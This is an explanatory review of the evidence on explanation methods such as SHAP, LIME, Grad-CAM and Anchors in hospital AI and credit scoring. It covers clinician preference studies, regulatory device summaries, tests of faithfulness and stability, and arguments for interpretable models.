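Evidence on explanation methods in healthcare comes from public documents about medical devices and from small studies in which clinicians compare explanations. In the most detailed US count of image-reading products, at least 59% gave no explanation. In the studies, clinicians mostly preferred SHAP or a similar chart of contributing factors. UK regulators have asked financial firms about explanation methods, but the latest questionnaire for the American Hospital Association's (2026) annual technology survey of US hospitals has no such question.

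### What hospital surveys cover

The questionnaire covers the kinds of AI a hospital uses, the tasks it uses them for, who developed the tools and who is accountable for evaluating them. Hospitals also report what share of their models they have tested on their own data for accuracy and bias, and what share they monitor once in use. The question closest to explainability is what share of tools the hospital has information on, covering their development, testing and use, such as test results or details of the training data. A hospital could have this information for every tool without its doctors being able to see why a particular patient got a high risk score.

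The questions on predictive models in the 2023 and 2024 rounds did not cover explanation methods either. All three are US surveys, and surveys in other countries may be more detailed.

In 2024, 71% of the responding hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health record, most often to estimate risks for inpatients. Of those users, 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy and 74% had tested at least some for bias, while 57% had tested most or all of their models for bias. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that fewer than half of hospitals with such tools evaluated them for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which analyses the 2024 survey, measures evaluation by accuracy, bias and monitoring, so testing explanations with nurses would not count.

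Hospitals may not know which explanation method their software uses. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their electronic health record supplier. The supplier probably decides whether a risk score appears alone or beside a list of contributing factors, and the hospital's IT manager may be unable to tell whether the list comes from SHAP.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a much smaller 2022 survey that did ask users whether they received explanations. Of the 40 computing and healthcare professionals surveyed, 11 (27.5%) received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

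### What marketed devices show

*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) has the best count of explanation features. It covers 104 AI products for reading medical images that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. It uses each product's public summary to record what the clinician sees.

Triage tools made up 61 of the 104 products (59%). They move suspicious scans to the front of the queue and give only a yes-or-no flag, with no mark on the image or other explanation, so at most 43 of the products can have offered any explanation. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, so a radiologist using one gets an alert about a possible bleed but not its location. The lack of explanation matters less in triage because the flag only changes how soon the radiologist looks at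 the scan, and the radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

Among products with an explanation, marking a location on the image was by far the most common type. Five products described a finding in words such as "round", five gave measurements such as its size, and one showed similar images from the training data. None offered counterfactuals, which are slightly altered versions of the image that change the prediction.

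The lead for location marks fits the popularity of Grad-CAM in imaging research, but it doesn't show that the products use Grad-CAM. McNamara and colleagues grouped products by what appears on the screen, so boxes and heatmaps both count as locations. A network trained to find lumps can draw a box around each one as its prediction. Grad-CAM instead produces a heatmap after the prediction, typically for a network that only scores the whole image.

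Definitions of an explanation also differ. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for assessing explanation features in medical imaging, lists possible forms including heatmaps, similar examples, counterfactuals and confidence ratings, but McNamara and colleagues treat a score as part of the prediction. A product that shows only a confidence score could therefore count as explained under the first definition but not the second.

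The count is also out of date. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices of all kinds by early 2026, according to *FDA AI Search* (Kavishwar and Lotter, 2026). Kavishwar and Lotter built a search engine for these devices because the FDA's own databases hold few details and the summaries are PDFs that users can't search.

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) assessed 519 FDA summaries for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, including explainability. Nearly a quarter had no evidence on any of the six, and most had evidence on only one or two. The researchers did not have access to the confidential files that manufacturers send to the FDA.

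If a summary doesn't mention a feature, that is only weak evidence that the device lacks it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found no study design in the summaries of 323 of 691 devices and no training sample size for 385. Manufacturers that omit such basic facts may well also omit a heatmap that their device provides.

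Public information is limited in Europe too. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* surveyed medium-to-high risk radiology products with the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell devices in the EU. Most had no public information on how the developers collected the training data or which patients it covered, and four had no published validation results.

### Fifteen heart specialists and three explanations

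Haas, Högemann and Thomas write that the explanation methods that recur in healthcare studies reflect "popularity rather than systematic comparison or rationale". They cite a review of 213 cardiac studies, of which only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals to evaluate explanations.

Their own study compared three explanations in interviews with 15 German health professionals: twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist. The participants had between one and 43 years of experience, and eight had never used AI at work. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and referrals, so people with an interest in digital medicine may be overrepresented.

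The interviews concerned a prototype that warns of decompensation, a worsening of heart failure that can put a patient in hospital. A random forest estimated the risk from seven blood measurements, including sodium, haemoglobin and NT-proBNP, a protein fragment that the heart releases under strain. The researchers had only 173 observations for building and testing the model and call it a proof of concept. They showed every participant the same patient and the same prediction, with three explanations:

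- SHAP, as a coloured bar chart of how much each measurement contributed to the risk
- Counterfactuals, as a table of three hypothetical versions of the patient with different values and a different risk
- Anchors, as a written rule with two conditions

Anchors is a post hoc method that looks for a rule with a few conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever the other inputs are. Here the rule placed the patient's risk between 67% and 100%.

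Participants were briefly introduced to each explanation, answered open questions about it, and then ranked all three. The table shows their rankings and, for two of the topics, how many participants made at least one positive comment. Some placings are derived from the mean ranks that Haas and colleagues report.

| Explanation | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last | Positive on understanding the prediction | Positive on usefulness |
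|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 12 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Counterfactuals | 1 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Anchors | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Participants liked SHAP mainly because it was quick to read. Ten praised the chart's presentation of the information, and eight praised the overview it gave. Ten also said it matched their clinical judgement. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP to matter most, and the chart showed that it did. This agreement probably helps doctors accept a tool, but it doesn't test whether the explanation faithfully reflects how the model works.

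Seven participants were unsure about some part of the chart, such as what a SHAP value is. Others wanted to see the normal range for each measurement, or its trend, because a steep rise can matter more than a single value.

Six participants misread the counterfactual table as one patient's measurements over time, and seven found it slow to read. Their medical objections were more serious. One cardiologist considered one sodium level incompatible with life, and worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt an unnecessary transfusion. The internist objected that doctors can't influence NT-proBNP directly. Unless developers add limits, a counterfactual search can propose changes that are impossible or unsafe in a patient.

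Ten participants thought the Anchors rule added little to what they already knew, but 11 commented positively on its usefulness, one more than for SHAP. Some thought it would suit a discharge letter, a general practitioner or a doctor working outside their own specialty. Anchors may have ranked last partly because cardiologists were ranking it, and they need less help than general practitioners in recognising the two main warning signs.

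Eight of the 15 wanted more than one type of explanation. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend showing SHAP by default, with counterfactuals one click away for doubtful or high-stakes cases and Anchors where a simple threshold helps.

If the 15 people had chosen their favourite at random, the chance of 12 or more picking SHAP would be about one in 3,500, so the preference within this group was not a fluke. It is harder to estimate how common the preference is among cardiology staff in general. Even a random sample of this size would leave a plausible range of about 55% to 93%, and this sample was not random.

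The study also doesn't show how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from their presentation. Participants saw SHAP as a chart, counterfactuals as a table of numbers and Anchors as text, and several said they preferred pictures for speed. Drawing counterfactuals as a chart, perhaps with arrows from the current value to the target, might narrow the gap.

### Other comparisons with clinicians

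Charts of contributing factors ranked first in two other studies, which used different models and explanations. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) covered ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Every clinician saw ten real COVID-19 cases, each with a prediction of whether the patient needed a hospital bed.

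For each patient, the clinicians chose which of three explanations they found most suitable. SHAP and a small decision tree fitted around the individual patient both explained a boosted tree model. The third was a Bayesian network, a separate model that diagrams how factors influence each other's probabilities and that people can in principle read directly. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of cases. The emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%.

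An emergency doctor who talked through the cases aloud said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. This doctor and an infectious disease specialist, who also talked through the cases, each spent an average of 17 seconds on SHAP and more than 30 on the tree. The choice of method may therefore depend on how a specialty already reasons, but two people are too few to establish this.

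The Bayesian network had the lowest ratings for both understanding and help with decisions. Inherently interpretable models are evidently not always easy to read. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that better training and design might have helped, and a simple scorecard might have done better than a network diagram.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three studies, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two US academic health systems. It used five synthetic patients and a deep network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Integrated Gradients produced the feature attributions, CoMTE the counterfactuals and Anchors the rules.

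For each patient, participants listed the five signs they thought most important, then saw the explanations one at a time and could revise their list after each. They also rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The table gives averages over the five patients.

| Measure | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
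| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of important signs | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Feature attribution did best on every measure, but by small margins. On the ratings, its lead was about a fifth of the distance between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

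The last row is more informative than a rating because it records what people did, but it shows only that the explanations changed their minds. The patients were synthetic and all designed to be at high risk, so participants had no false alarms to catch, and there was no correct list of signs to compare with theirs.

Physicians considered explanations more important after seeing them, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses rely more on protocols and so have less use for explanations. Of the 39 participants, 30 preferred the top few factors to a full list, and 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together.

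For images, the comparison is mostly between types of heatmap. Haas and colleagues describe a 2024 survey in which 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, compared Grad-CAM and LIME on chest X-rays showing pneumonia and COVID-19. The clinicians rated the two about equally for clinical relevance and ease of understanding, but generally preferred Grad-CAM, which they considered more coherent and accurate.

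Radiologists may want more than a heatmap. In the interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists discussing AI for chest X-rays considered the heatmap and a confidence level for each finding the most essential features, though one cared mainly about the heatmap. Others wanted the software to give its reasons, for example by distinguishing a calcified nodule from a soft-tissue mass. Grad-CAM shows where the evidence lies but can't make that distinction, so another part of the system would have to.

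These studies mostly did not test clinicians' views on similar past cases as explanations. Haas, Bergomi, Brown and their colleagues did not offer them, and only one of the 104 FDA-cleared products did.

### Liking an explanation and deciding better with it

Ratings of trust and usefulness measure how an explanation seems to its reader. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness users perceive. A higher trust rating is a bad sign if the explanation raises trust in a model that is often wrong.

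In the Italian study, clinicians who liked SHAP still accepted most of the wrong predictions. Bergomi and colleagues deliberately chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions. Over 100 judgements, that means they accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. "Wrong" here means different from what the hospital decided during the pandemic, and some cases were probably borderline. The study can't show that SHAP or any other explanation caused the agreement, because the clinicians saw all three explanations before giving their opinion and no group worked without explanations.

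*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews imaging studies and reports that 37 of them, or 72.5%, used heatmaps or other attribution methods. Clinicians generally rated these methods well, but in one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons were barely more accurate with the AI's prediction and explanations than with the prediction alone.

Some panels are too small to show even what clinicians prefer. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution gave SHAP average scores between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions. The researchers caution that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

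The German, Italian and US studies are somewhat stronger evidence together than separately, because a feature attribution method came first in each, across 64 participants, three countries and three different models. They are reasonable evidence that hospital clinicians like a short, visual list of contributing factors. They are much weaker evidence for SHAP in particular, since the US study used another attribution method and none of the three included LIME.

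None of them included an additive model either. Its points can also be shown as a bar chart with one bar per input. That chart would be completely faithful to the model, and a clinician might not be able to tell it from a SHAP chart. Haas and colleagues recommend inherently interpretable models over post hoc explanations where feasible, even though 12 of their 15 participants ranked SHAP first.

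## How accurate and stable the popular methods are in tests

Clinicians in three countries liked charts of contributing factors, but their approval doesn't show that the charts match how the model works. In technical tests, SHAP usually gives more consistent results than LIME when repeated. Grad-CAM locates disease on chest X-rays better than other heatmap methods but worse than radiologists. All three methods can mislead in ways that readers can't see in the chart or heatmap.

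Most tests measure either faithfulness or stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input or the program's random choices change slightly. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a chart that ranked income first for every applicant would be perfectly stable but often wrong.

### SHAP and the comparison group

In the loan example, SHAP compared an applicant with low income and high debt with all applicants, and gave debt 9.25 points and income 5.25. Now let the reference data be people the lender approved in earlier years, under a looser cut-off. Of this group, 20% have low income and, independently, 20% have high debt. The average prediction is

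$$0.04\times40+0.16\times20+0.16\times10+0.64\times5=9.6$$

Revealing only the applicant's low income raises the average to $0.2\times40+0.8\times20=24$. Revealing only the high debt raises it to $0.2\times40+0.8\times10=16$. Revealing both gives 40, as before.

| Order of arrival | Added by low income | Added by high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 24 − 9.6 = 14.4 | 40 − 24 = 16 |
| Debt, then income | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 9.6 = 6.4 |
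| Average (SHAP value) | 19.2 | 11.2 |

Income is now the leading reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Low income sets this person apart from four in five approved borrowers but from only one in five applicants. If half of the reference group has high debt, income comes first whenever fewer than two-thirds have low income. A lender could change which reason comes first just by drawing its reference data from a different branch.

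The choice of reference data also changes explanations when the data is real. Psychoula and colleagues explained one fraudulent card payment twice, first with only genuine payments as reference data and then with only fraudulent ones. The explanations of a logistic regression, a decision tree and a naive Bayes model (a simple probability formula) stayed fairly consistent. Those of random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, which most need a post hoc explanation, changed more. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions like the choice of reference data, and ask researchers to report that data with the result.

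### Correlated inputs

SHAP also needs a rule for handling correlated inputs. For example, a model might predict a 30% risk for people with low income and 10% for people with high income, and ignore their monthly spending. If half of the people in the data have low income and low spending, and the other half have high income and high spending, the average prediction is 20%. For someone with low income, the marginal version of SHAP gives income 10 percentage points and spending none, because changing the spending figure never changes the output. The conditional version gives each 5 points, because in this data anyone with low spending also has low income.

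According to Chen and colleagues, the marginal version of Shapley values describes the model's formula, while the conditional version can reveal hidden dependencies. Researchers have argued over the choice since at least 2019, when *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) showed that it can change the attributions in kind as well as in size. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds difficulties with both, because the marginal version runs the model on unrealistic cases and the conditional version requires another model of how the inputs relate.

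*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes a proposal to choose between the marginal and conditional versions according to purpose. The marginal version suits a refused applicant who wants to know what the model used. An investigator looking for inputs that stand in for ethnicity or sex may learn more from the conditional version. A chart labelled only "SHAP" doesn't show which version the developer ran.

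### Proofs that SHAP can rank the wrong input first

Since 2023 one group of researchers has argued that SHAP has a deeper flaw, which remains even when the program computes every value exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that SHAP can give credit to an input that is irrelevant to a prediction while giving none to a relevant one. The group calls an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other inputs are.

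*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example of a model with two inputs, A and B, each on or off with equal probability. If A is on, the output is 1. If A is off, the output is 1.5 when B is on and −0.5 when B is off. In the case to explain, both inputs are on, so the output is 1. Input A alone guarantees this result, whether B is on or off.

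| What SHAP reveals | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| A is on | 1 |
| B is on | 1.25 |
| Both are on | 1 |

If A is added first, it raises the output by 0.25, and if it is added second, it lowers the output by 0.25, so its SHAP value is zero. B raises the output by 0.5 if it is added first and leaves it unchanged if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The chart would give all the credit to B, the input that had no effect on this output.

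The group has since widened its results, which are open to the objection that toy models prove little about real ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can arise with any number of yes-or-no inputs, and Létoffé and colleagues give an example with a continuous model, whose output never jumps. These results don't establish how often the problem occurs in a typical credit or hospital model, a question the 2023 paper leaves to future work.

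Another reply is that SHAP measures something different, because it averages over what a reader might learn first, and B does matter to someone who doesn't yet know A. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates this defence and asks what the numbers could mean that would not mislead a decision-maker. The complaint has force, because most readers take a bar of length zero to mean the input made no difference. But the reply is correct about the mathematics. SHAP guarantees zero credit only for an input that never changes the average output, whatever else is known, and A doesn't meet that condition.

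In the loan example, the input that SHAP ranks first depends on whether it is explaining the risk score or the decision. Suppose again that the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 15%. Low income guarantees refusal, because the risk is then 20% or 40%, but high debt does not, because someone with a high income and high debt has a risk of 10%. By the logical definition, income is the only relevant input for the refusal, yet SHAP, with all applicants as reference data, ranked debt first. This happened because the lender ran SHAP on the risk score. If it runs SHAP on the decision itself, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, income gets 0.2 and debt gets zero.

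Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but assign a group of inputs 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which approaches the problem from database theory, reaches a similar diagnosis and proposes another measure built from the same minimal sets. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under their corrected scores and ordinary SHAP on 11 data sets, rating similarity from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.84 on a small set of flower measurements to zero on images of handwritten digits. For boosted trees they were between 0.05 and 0.43. These figures measure agreement with a rival definition of importance, so they count against SHAP only for readers who accept that definition.

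Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some explanation methods, including SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a fairly flexible model behaves. The proof covers methods whose credits add up to the prediction and which explain the sum of two models by the sum of their explanations. The researchers recommend deciding on the exact question and then querying the model directly. For example, a single query, which returns 20%, tells the lender whether paying off the debt would help the loan applicant.

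*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) later examined when explanations help. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model could treat other cases that the prediction alone leaves open. For decision trees of unlimited depth and continuous inputs such as exact income, SHAP explanations are never informative. A case's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with it. A deep enough tree can put each of the other applicants in a separate small region containing none of those cases, and so give them any predictions without changing the explanation.

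A tree with a depth of at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can divide the inputs into only that many boxes, and this limit makes SHAP informative. Similar limits apply to counterfactuals and to Anchors, the method that produces rules. Developers usually cap the depth of their trees, but a boosted model adds many trees together. The fraud model that Psychoula and colleagues built has 100 trees up to 12 levels deep, which is equivalent to a single tree of up to 1,200 levels, so the guarantee would be very weak. An explanation also needs to rule out only one pattern of behaviour to count as informative.

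### LIME's random copies and its neighbourhood

LIME's instability comes mainly from random sampling. It explains a case by querying the model on randomly altered copies, so a new run can give a different answer. *S-LIME* (2021) describes a test on breast cancer data with a random forest of 500 trees. Across 100 runs of LIME on the same case, only three inputs consistently appeared in the top five. Using more copies helps, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) treats an explanation as stable only if repeated runs give statistically equal results.

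The other choice is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a copy loses weight as it differs more from the original. In the loan example, LIME halved a copy's weight for each input that differed, and its formula gave income 25 points and debt 15. The formula gives 30 and 20 if copies lose almost all their weight at the first difference, and 22.5 and 12.5 if all copies count equally. Income stays ahead of debt here because the model is so simple.

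A LIME explanation can change with the width of the neighbourhood used to fit it. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) considers a class that forms a band in the middle of the data, as if only mid-sized loans were risky. Near the edge of the band, a narrow neighbourhood gives a steep slope. A wide one also takes in the far side, where the risk falls again, and gives a very different slope. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that changing the kernel settings, which define the neighbourhood, can easily reverse an explanation, and that there is no effective way to find the best settings. *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the right width as a subject of discussion.

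*GLIME* (2023) traces much of LIME's instability on images to its narrow default kernel width. Many altered copies of the image get tiny weights, so LIME needs a great many copies before its explanation stabilizes. The copies also tend to look very unlike the original image, which undermines the claim that the explanation is local.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared LIME with KernelSHAP. Patel trained a random forest on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then explained the same 120 people repeatedly with different random numbers. LIME's explanations were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP's. The comparison was unequal because KernelSHAP averaged over about 60,000 artificial cases per explanation and LIME used 5,000. But 5,000 is LIME's default for tabular data, so an ordinary user would probably see similar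 noise.

Patel also grouped people's ages into bands before passing them to the unchanged model. With three equal-sized groups, for example, the model received an age of 67 for everyone aged 44 to 90. Its classification changed for at most 5.8% of people. Yet 45% to 94% of people, depending on the version of the experiment, kept the same class but had a large change in their SHAP credits. The ranking of inputs barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same, but a user who quoted the percentages could have given two different accounts of the same decision.

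LIME does better under some definitions of stability. In tests on German Credit, a public file of 1,000 loan applicants, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) rates LIME as the most stable of six methods. But *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), which tests whether the top-ranked features stay the same over repeated runs, ranks SHAP first. Most of the evidence favours SHAP on repeatability, and a bank can easily check its own case by running the explanation ten times.

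### When the model is retrained

Lenders and hospitals retrain their models, and a ranking of inputs that changes with each version is hard to defend even if every explanation is faithful. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports the SHAP rankings from 100 models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. The positions of inputs in the middle of the ranking varied much more.

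*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compares SHAP rankings of credit-scoring inputs from year to year. At least nine of the top ten inputs stayed the same in each comparison, but their order shifted, and income and employment counted for more during downturns. Some of that movement is desirable, since the causes of default change in a recession.

Switching to another type of model changes the top-ranked inputs more than retraining the same type does. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which looks at how companies choose between ways of moving freight, reports that two types of model typically shared about three of their top five inputs. Retraining the same type of tree model preserved the top five much better. The models include boosted trees and random forests, which banks also use, though lending is very different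 from freight. In all these tests, the top input in a SHAP chart is safer to rely on than the fourth or fifth.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Some methods respond strongly to edges, so a heatmap on an X-ray can look convincing because it traces the ribs and the heart, whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputing the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

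Grad-CAM passed the test because its heatmaps changed when the model's weights did. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmap by a fine-grained map of edges to make it look sharper, failed, so its more attractive images were less trustworthy. Binder and colleagues (2023) later objected in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that researchers can read too much into the test, since uninformative heatmaps can also score well. Passing removes one reason to distrust a method but does little to show that its heatmaps are faithful to the model.

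*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) tested seven heatmap methods on several networks and compared how accurately they located disease with how accurately radiologists did on the same images. Grad-CAM generally did better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of them on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as its coarse grid would suggest. Its heatmaps were also more accurate when the network was more confident, so they were least reliable in the uncertain cases where a doctor would most want help.

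Arun and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied a wider set of tests to eight heatmap methods. They checked whether the heatmap found the disease, whether it changed when they randomised the network's weights, and whether it stayed similar when they retrained the network or used a different design. Every method failed at least one test, and all located disease less accurately than networks trained for that purpose. If a hospital mainly wants to know where the abnormality is, a network trained to locate it is the better tool.

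A heatmap may match a radiologist's outline poorly for two reasons. It may fail to show which parts of the image the network used, or it may show them correctly when the network relied on something other than the disease, such as a metal token in the corner of the film. Telling these apart requires testing the network, for example by covering the highlighted area and seeing whether the score falls.

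### When methods disagree about the same prediction

Developers who use several explanation methods often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 had run into this problem. Most said two methods disagreed when they named different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist described a refused loan for which one explanation showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

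Krishna and colleagues ran six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on the German Credit dataset, data on criminal defendants, news articles and photographs. The methods often disagreed. They disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, than on the defendant data, which has seven, and at least as much for a neural network as for a logistic regression. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, where both scored the same large patches.

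In the same study, 25 practitioners and researchers compared pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. That preference may reflect SHAP's reputation more than its performance, since the participants had no correct answer to check against.

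Later work on credit risk has also found that LIME and SHAP disagree. In the German Credit tests from 2025, LIME shared only six top inputs with the SHAP methods. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Zhang, Chen and Tian, 2025) compared the average LIME and SHAP effects of 16 financial measures in models that predicted defaults among 6,471 bond issuers. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the similarity was 0.35 for a logistic regression, 0.17 for a decision tree, 0.14 for a random forest and −0.02 for XGBoost.

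Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline as a loss of interpretability in the more complex models, but the numbers are less reliable than this implies. Only 50 issuers defaulted, so a test set of one in five issuers would contain about ten defaults. They also averaged positive and negative effects across issuers, which lets large effects cancel out. For the logistic regression, one measure had a SHAP value of over 23 while most were below 1, so that measure dominates the comparison.

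As the loan example showed, disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. But a lender that keeps both charts on file has two lists of reasons for one decision. It has no technical basis for choosing between them unless it has first decided which question the explanation has to answer.

### Hiding a biased model

LIME and SHAP both send the model artificial cases, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Patel and Krishna et al. both cite *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), in which Slack and colleagues hid a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. In this attack, the developer trains a detector to tell real cases from artificial ones. The system then applies a discriminatory rule to cases that look real and a harmless rule to cases that look artificial. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly examine the harmless rule, even though real applicants face the discriminatory one.

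Günther and colleagues show the same weakness mathematically, using two inputs that are always equal in the real data. Marginal SHAP values also depend on the model's output for cases where those inputs differ, so a developer can change the SHAP values without changing the prediction for any real person.

Developers can also manipulate explanations by simpler means. Patel reports earlier work by Hwang and colleagues in which ordinary data preparation, such as putting ages into bands, changed SHAP importance scores. A developer could exploit this to make a discriminatory model look neutral. Choosing the reference data to get a desired explanation could mislead in a similar way and takes almost no programming. These attacks require intent, so they matter less to a bank checking its own model than to an outside auditor who sees only the explanations. An auditor with access to the model can avoid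 the problem by testing outcomes, for example by comparing refusal rates for similar applicants from different groups.

### Tests on credit models

Testing an explanation's accuracy requires a known right answer, which real loan files don't provide. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó therefore generated artificial loan data, choosing which inputs affected default. They trained complex models on the data and checked whether SHAP and permutation importance picked out the right inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite this work as an example of how to assess explanations of credit decisions. SHAP did better, but the results varied a good deal with the data and the model. The test doesn't separate errors in the explanation from errors in the model, since an explanation could miss an important input because the model had failed to learn it.

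FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers on a broader test of credit tools, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). It covered open-source methods and products from seven technology companies. Some tools reliably identified the inputs behind a model's predictions, even for complex models, but no tool was best at every task. These results are more encouraging than the impossibility proofs but don't contradict them, because the proofs show that a method can fail on some model, while FinRegLab tested the tools on credit models.

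Psychoula and colleagues treated the weights of a logistic regression as the correct explanation. For one card payment, SHAP's top ten inputs included eight of the regression's top ten, and LIME's included seven. The difference is only one input, and the benchmark is doubtful. A complex model may well be right to use different inputs from a regression, and weights that describe all payments needn't match the explanation of one. With so many inputs that were categories, such as card type or email provider, the simpler model that LIME builds to approximate the original also gave quite different predictions from it.

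Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger benchmark in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, testing LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (which removes one input at a time) on 32 data sets from many fields. They measured faithfulness by changing inputs and checking whether the predictions moved as the explanation implied. They also compared cases that every model got right with cases that every model got wrong. Explanation quality did not always follow prediction quality and seemed to depend more on the data set. An accurate model can therefore have poor explanations, and a faithful explanation does not show that the prediction is correct.

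### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a separate explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, the people affected can't tell whether theirs is among the 10% where it is wrong.

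Rudin also disputes that readable models are much less accurate. She argues that when the data are tabular and the inputs are meaningful, many models usually predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Her best-known example is a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use.

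In the loan example, the loss can be small, but it depends heavily on the model's design. A scorecard that adds percentage points fits the four groups of applicants badly, while a logistic regression, which adds points on the scale of log-odds, fits them almost perfectly. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. The table gives each model's best fit, with the four groups weighted by their actual shares of applicants.

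| Applicant | Tree's prediction | Adding percentage points | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 40% | 38.5% | 39.8% |
| Low income, low debt | 20% | 21.5% | 20.2% |
| High income, high debt | 10% | 16% | 10.7% |
| High income, low debt | 5% | −1% | 4.3% |

With a 15% cut-off, the crude scorecard would refuse applicants with high income and high debt, whom the tree would approve. It also predicts a negative risk, which is impossible. The logistic regression makes the same decisions as the tree for all four groups.

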